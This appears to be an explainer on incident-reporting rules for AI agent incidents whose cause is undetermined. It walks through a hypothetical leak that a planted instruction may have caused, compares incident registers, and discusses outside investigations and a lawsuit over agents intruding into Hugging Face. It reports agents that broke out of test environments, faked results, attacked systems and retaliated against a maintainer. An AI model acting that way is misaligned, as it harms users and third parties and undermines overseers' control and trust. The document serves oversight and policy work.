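| NIS2 | Generally no, but suspicion can lower the threshold for cloud providers | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Applies through each country's law |
| GDPR | No | 72 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| SEC | No | Four business days after finding the incident material | In force for listed companies |
| CIRCIA | Unclear for an agent's own error | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Final rule pending on 10 November |
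| AI Act, Article 73 | No | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | High-risk rules postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Only partly, for access to weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since 1 January 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version applies when it reports.

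### A leak after 24 hours

Suppose a large cloud software company operates in the EU and is listed in New York. On Monday at 10:00, its staff notice that an AI customer-support agent has answered a ticket with a file containing the names, addresses and account numbers of 40,000 customers. The agent had read an attachment to the ticket, but the log contains only the attachment's filename.

By Tuesday at 10:00, the investigators know what the agent sent and that nobody had given it permission. They don't know why the agent sent it. The attachment may have contained a planted instruction, or the agent may have confused two files. The company has to work out which duties apply while the cause is undetermined.

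The GDPR almost certainly applies, because a stranger has customers' account numbers, which puts those customers at risk. EU regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The 72 hours therefore started on Monday, even though nobody knew the cause. If the risk is high, the company also has to tell the customers without undue delay. Regulators consider the risk greater when the people holding the data have unknown or possibly malicious intentions, so an unexplained request for the file is a reason to warn customers early.

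Whether NIS2 requires a report may depend on whether the leak was an attack or a malfunction. If the service has two million users in the EU, the 5% threshold is 100,000, and a leak affecting 40,000 falls short. But if the company suspects a malicious action, the leak counts as significant whatever its size. The unread attachment and the outside address give the company a reasonable basis for suspicion, so it should send the early warning by Tuesday at 10:00. If the suspicion proves wrong, the company will have sent an unnecessary form, but if it fails to report a real attack, other companies may miss a useful warning.

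The SEC's rule applies only if the leak is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has to decide this without unreasonable delay, and it doesn't need to know the cause first. If it decides on Wednesday that the leak is material, its disclosure is due the following Tuesday. CIRCIA imposes no duty yet. According to Mascellino, only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and they probably wouldn't cover an ordinary support agent. SB 53 doesn't apply to a company that only uses someone else's model. The model's developer wouldn't have to report the leak under SB 53 either, since it caused no injury or catastrophic harm.

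The early warning could truthfully say:

- On Monday at 10:00, we learned that an AI agent had sent a file containing data on about 40,000 customers to one outside address. We had not permitted this, and we have disconnected the agent.
- We suspect that a malicious instruction in an attachment caused the disclosure, but we have not established this. The agent may also have sent the wrong file by mistake.
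- Our logs do not contain the text of the attachment. We are trying to recover it and will report what we find.

The third statement matters because a company without the relevant text could truthfully write that it had found no evidence of malicious activity. Most readers would assume somebody had looked in the right place. The company should also explain what it means by "unlawful or malicious". An accidental disclosure can break privacy law, so a company could answer "yes" to that question because of a mistake, and without an explanation an official would then record the mistake as an attack.

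The forensic software company Elcomsoft points out that Hugging Face's first public notice about its intrusion was clear about what the company didn't know, so OpenAI's announcement five days later added to that part of the notice without contradicting it. That part is a good example, but the notice's references to an "attacker" have proved less accurate.

In the example, NIS2 requires the company to update its early warning with a fuller notification by Thursday at 10:00. If the investigators have recovered the attachment by then and it contains an ordinary invoice, the company should withdraw its suspicion or explain why it still has one. A final report is due within a month of that notification. It has to give the root cause that is "likely to have triggered the incident", so a probable cause is enough. The directive allows a progress report instead if the incident is still going on, but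 not because the investigation is unfinished. If the company has contained the leak but still can't explain it, the final report should list the remaining explanations and describe the missing evidence.

The GDPR lets a company provide information as it becomes available. The SEC requires a company to say in its first disclosure which required information it doesn't yet have, and to amend the disclosure within four business days of obtaining that information. The required information includes the nature of the incident, so a company that described a leak as an attack should probably amend its disclosure if it later finds that a malfunction caused the leak.

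### How registers record intent

Officials and researchers later count incidents from registers, and each register has its own way of recording intent.

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near harm involving AI systems, whether or not anyone intended it. An early classification scheme for its entries, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted intent into "accidental", "deliberate or expected", and "unclear". "Unclear" is the correct label for the leaked file. The "deliberate or expected" category combines two different situations, since a developer might expect an agent to send the wrong file occasionally without wanting it to.

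The AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies the causes of risks by three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" category. Harm is "intentional" if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the term can apply to an AI. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as an intentional act by an AI, although no person intended it. Anyone counting attacks with these categories should therefore look for harm classified as both human and intentional. For the leaked file, the first two answers are uncertain, because a planted instruction would make the cause human and intentional, while a mix-up of files would make it AI and unintentional. MIT designed the categories for risks described in documents, where "other" often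 means only that the writer didn't specify, so the number of "other" entries isn't a reliable count of cases that somebody investigated and couldn't resolve.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, builds on that definition and has 29 criteria. Because the definition covers both use and malfunction, a company can report a leak before deciding whether it was an attack.

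ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is more demanding about causes. It sorts telecommunications incidents into four main classes of root cause: system failures, human errors, malicious actions and natural phenomena. A mix-up by the agent would presumably count as a system failure, a planted instruction as a malicious action, and an employee's badly worded request as a human error. None of the four classes properly fits a case whose cause is undetermined. The classes worked reasonably well for cut cables and power failures, because engineers can usually find the causes of those.

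CISA's new reporting form, announced in November 2026, assumes an adversary even more strongly. According to Mascellino, it asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. It also describes activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for adversaries' behaviour. An agent that sent the wrong file fits none of these categories well. The nearest might be an insider threat, since the agent had legitimate access, but an analyst would then probably look for a disloyal employee. CISA wants the extra detail so that it can connect related attacks. The form seems well suited to that, but it would be a poor source for estimating how often agents malfunction.

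AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) instead records the state of each investigation. It lists the deletion of Summer Yue's emails as having no published investigation, and notes that nobody else has examined Yue's explanation. In another case, a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's code change, and the agent then researched the maintainer and published a personal attack. Nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent, and people disagree about how far it acted by itself. The register marks this case "attribution blocked", which is much more informative than "other".

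### What happens to the unknown cases

Excluding unknown cases gives an accurate share of incidents that were attacks only if attacks and malfunctions are equally easy to resolve, and they may well not be. Attackers can delete their planted instructions, which makes attacks harder to confirm. But investigators can often confirm an attack by finding one planted instruction, whereas confirming a malfunction requires checking every route an attacker could have used.

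Suppose 40 of 100 incidents are attacks and 60 are malfunctions. In the first version, investigators resolve 30% of the attacks and 70% of the malfunctions. In the second, those rates are swapped. The table shows the share of incidents the analyst would report as attacks.

| Treatment of unknown cases | Attacks harder to resolve | Malfunctions harder to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12 of 54 (22%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
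| Count them as malfunctions | 12% | 28% |
| Count them as attacks | 58% | 82% |
| Report them separately | Between 12% and 58% | Between 28% and 82% |

The true share is 40% in both versions, and only the last row is consistent with it in both. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 22% or 61%, depending on the version, which would suggest opposite priorities to someone deciding whether to fund catching attackers or making agents more reliable.

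These errors can spread from one register to another. Under NIS2, each country sends ENISA an anonymised summary of its incidents every three months. If officials in one country count unexplained leaks as malicious and officials in another count them as system failures, the EU's total will combine figures counted in different ways, and nobody will be able to separate them without the original reports. A register that counts early warnings can also include suspicions that companies had good reason to report at 24 hours but later withdrew. It should instead count the causes given in final reports, and publish how many remain undetermined.

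### Who gains from each explanation

The people who report an incident usually have a stake in what caused it. A company that deployed an agent may prefer to report an attack, because customers tend to sympathise with a victim more than with a business that gave a faulty agent access to their records. Its insurance may also cover attacks but not its own mistakes. But reporting an attack could mean admitting that an intruder is still in the company's systems, so some companies will prefer to call the incident a malfunction.

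The agent's developer may prefer to blame the user for writing a vague request, granting too much access or approving an action without reading it. This is often at least partly true, which makes it hard to dispute. Blaming the user also lets the developer avoid changing the product or warning other customers. The user has reason to blame the agent.

A company may sincerely believe an explanation that suits it. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins mostly blamed a faulty test setup, but it withdrew part of that account after running more tests. Few customers could have run those tests, so the first account might have gone uncorrected if Anthropic had not kept investigating.

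Some rules reduce the risks of reporting. Under NIS2, "the mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability. In the United States, a federal programme can protect information from disclosure when companies give it to CISA voluntarily. These protections encourage companies to report, but companies may still be tempted to choose a convenient cause. Requiring evidence for the stated cause would help, as would having the report signed by someone who isn't responsible for the agent.

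Companies also choose which incidents to make public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the company disclosed at most about a third of the cases. Many of these test incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company, and public disclosure differs from a required report to a regulator. Still, the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for estimating how often agents malfunction.

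### Independent investigators

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, AI companies would systematically log misbehaviour by their agents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the most serious cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or faking results.

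METR wants investigators to find out what happened and how the behaviour arose, including whether particular training runs had rewarded it. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data and retrain a model to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

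The investigation METR and Redwood Research then carried out at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. Three researchers worked at the company for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of these, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The researchers found that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible, but that answer could also take some of the blame off the model.

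The agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. About 95% of the agents involved ran on that model, which the researchers couldn't query.

Some readers of the report objected that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. They also argued that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation can redact the result and refuse access next time. The first objection is hard to dispute, and METR itself describes many of the limits. The second is a fair warning about future investigations, but it doesn't make this report's findings unreliable. METR took no payment and did not think OpenAI had redacted anything else important to its conclusions. The report also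 contains plenty that OpenAI might have preferred not to publish. When the first data proved insufficient, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more.

The agents' reasoning and instructions make it very unlikely that a person told them to attack Hugging Face. But the researchers' scope excluded training, so they couldn't check whether anyone had tampered with it. Nothing suggests that anyone had, and the agents' conduct can be explained without tampering. Still, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that training wasn't tampered with.

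The investigation also depended on OpenAI for its tools. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits. Their AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the intrusion. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it could have detected this. Checking a sample of the work with another developer's model would have been a sensible precaution.

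The terms of external review vary between companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. However, they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but not check the underlying facts. Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects its future reviews to have different terms.

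In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed from AI systems. The hearing's title referred to "AI Agent Attacks", but the hearing was mainly about an intrusion that no person had ordered. A government investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on a company's goodwill to get it, and could bring questions about training and safeguards back into scope.

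### A lawsuit without an attacker

California has such powers for some purposes. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Xinhua, the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community. It is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and make the defendants surrender any profits from the practices.

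Neither claim requires an outside attacker. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". On this theory, the company did wrong before the agents acted. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The state therefore has to prove what OpenAI knew and did, but not that OpenAI or anyone else wanted a break-in.

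OpenAI disputes the state's approach. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the intrusion, and to stronger safeguards. If other laboratories had identified the same problem, suing only one of them might seem unfair, but this could also support the state's argument that the danger was foreseeable. The court has not yet ruled on these questions.

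The suit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, so a company's public statements can become evidence against it. A company that describes a malfunction as an attack, or says it found no sign of an attacker when it lacks the relevant logs, may create a second legal problem. Reporting the cause as undetermined avoids that problem but doesn't protect the company from a claim that it should have had better safeguards.
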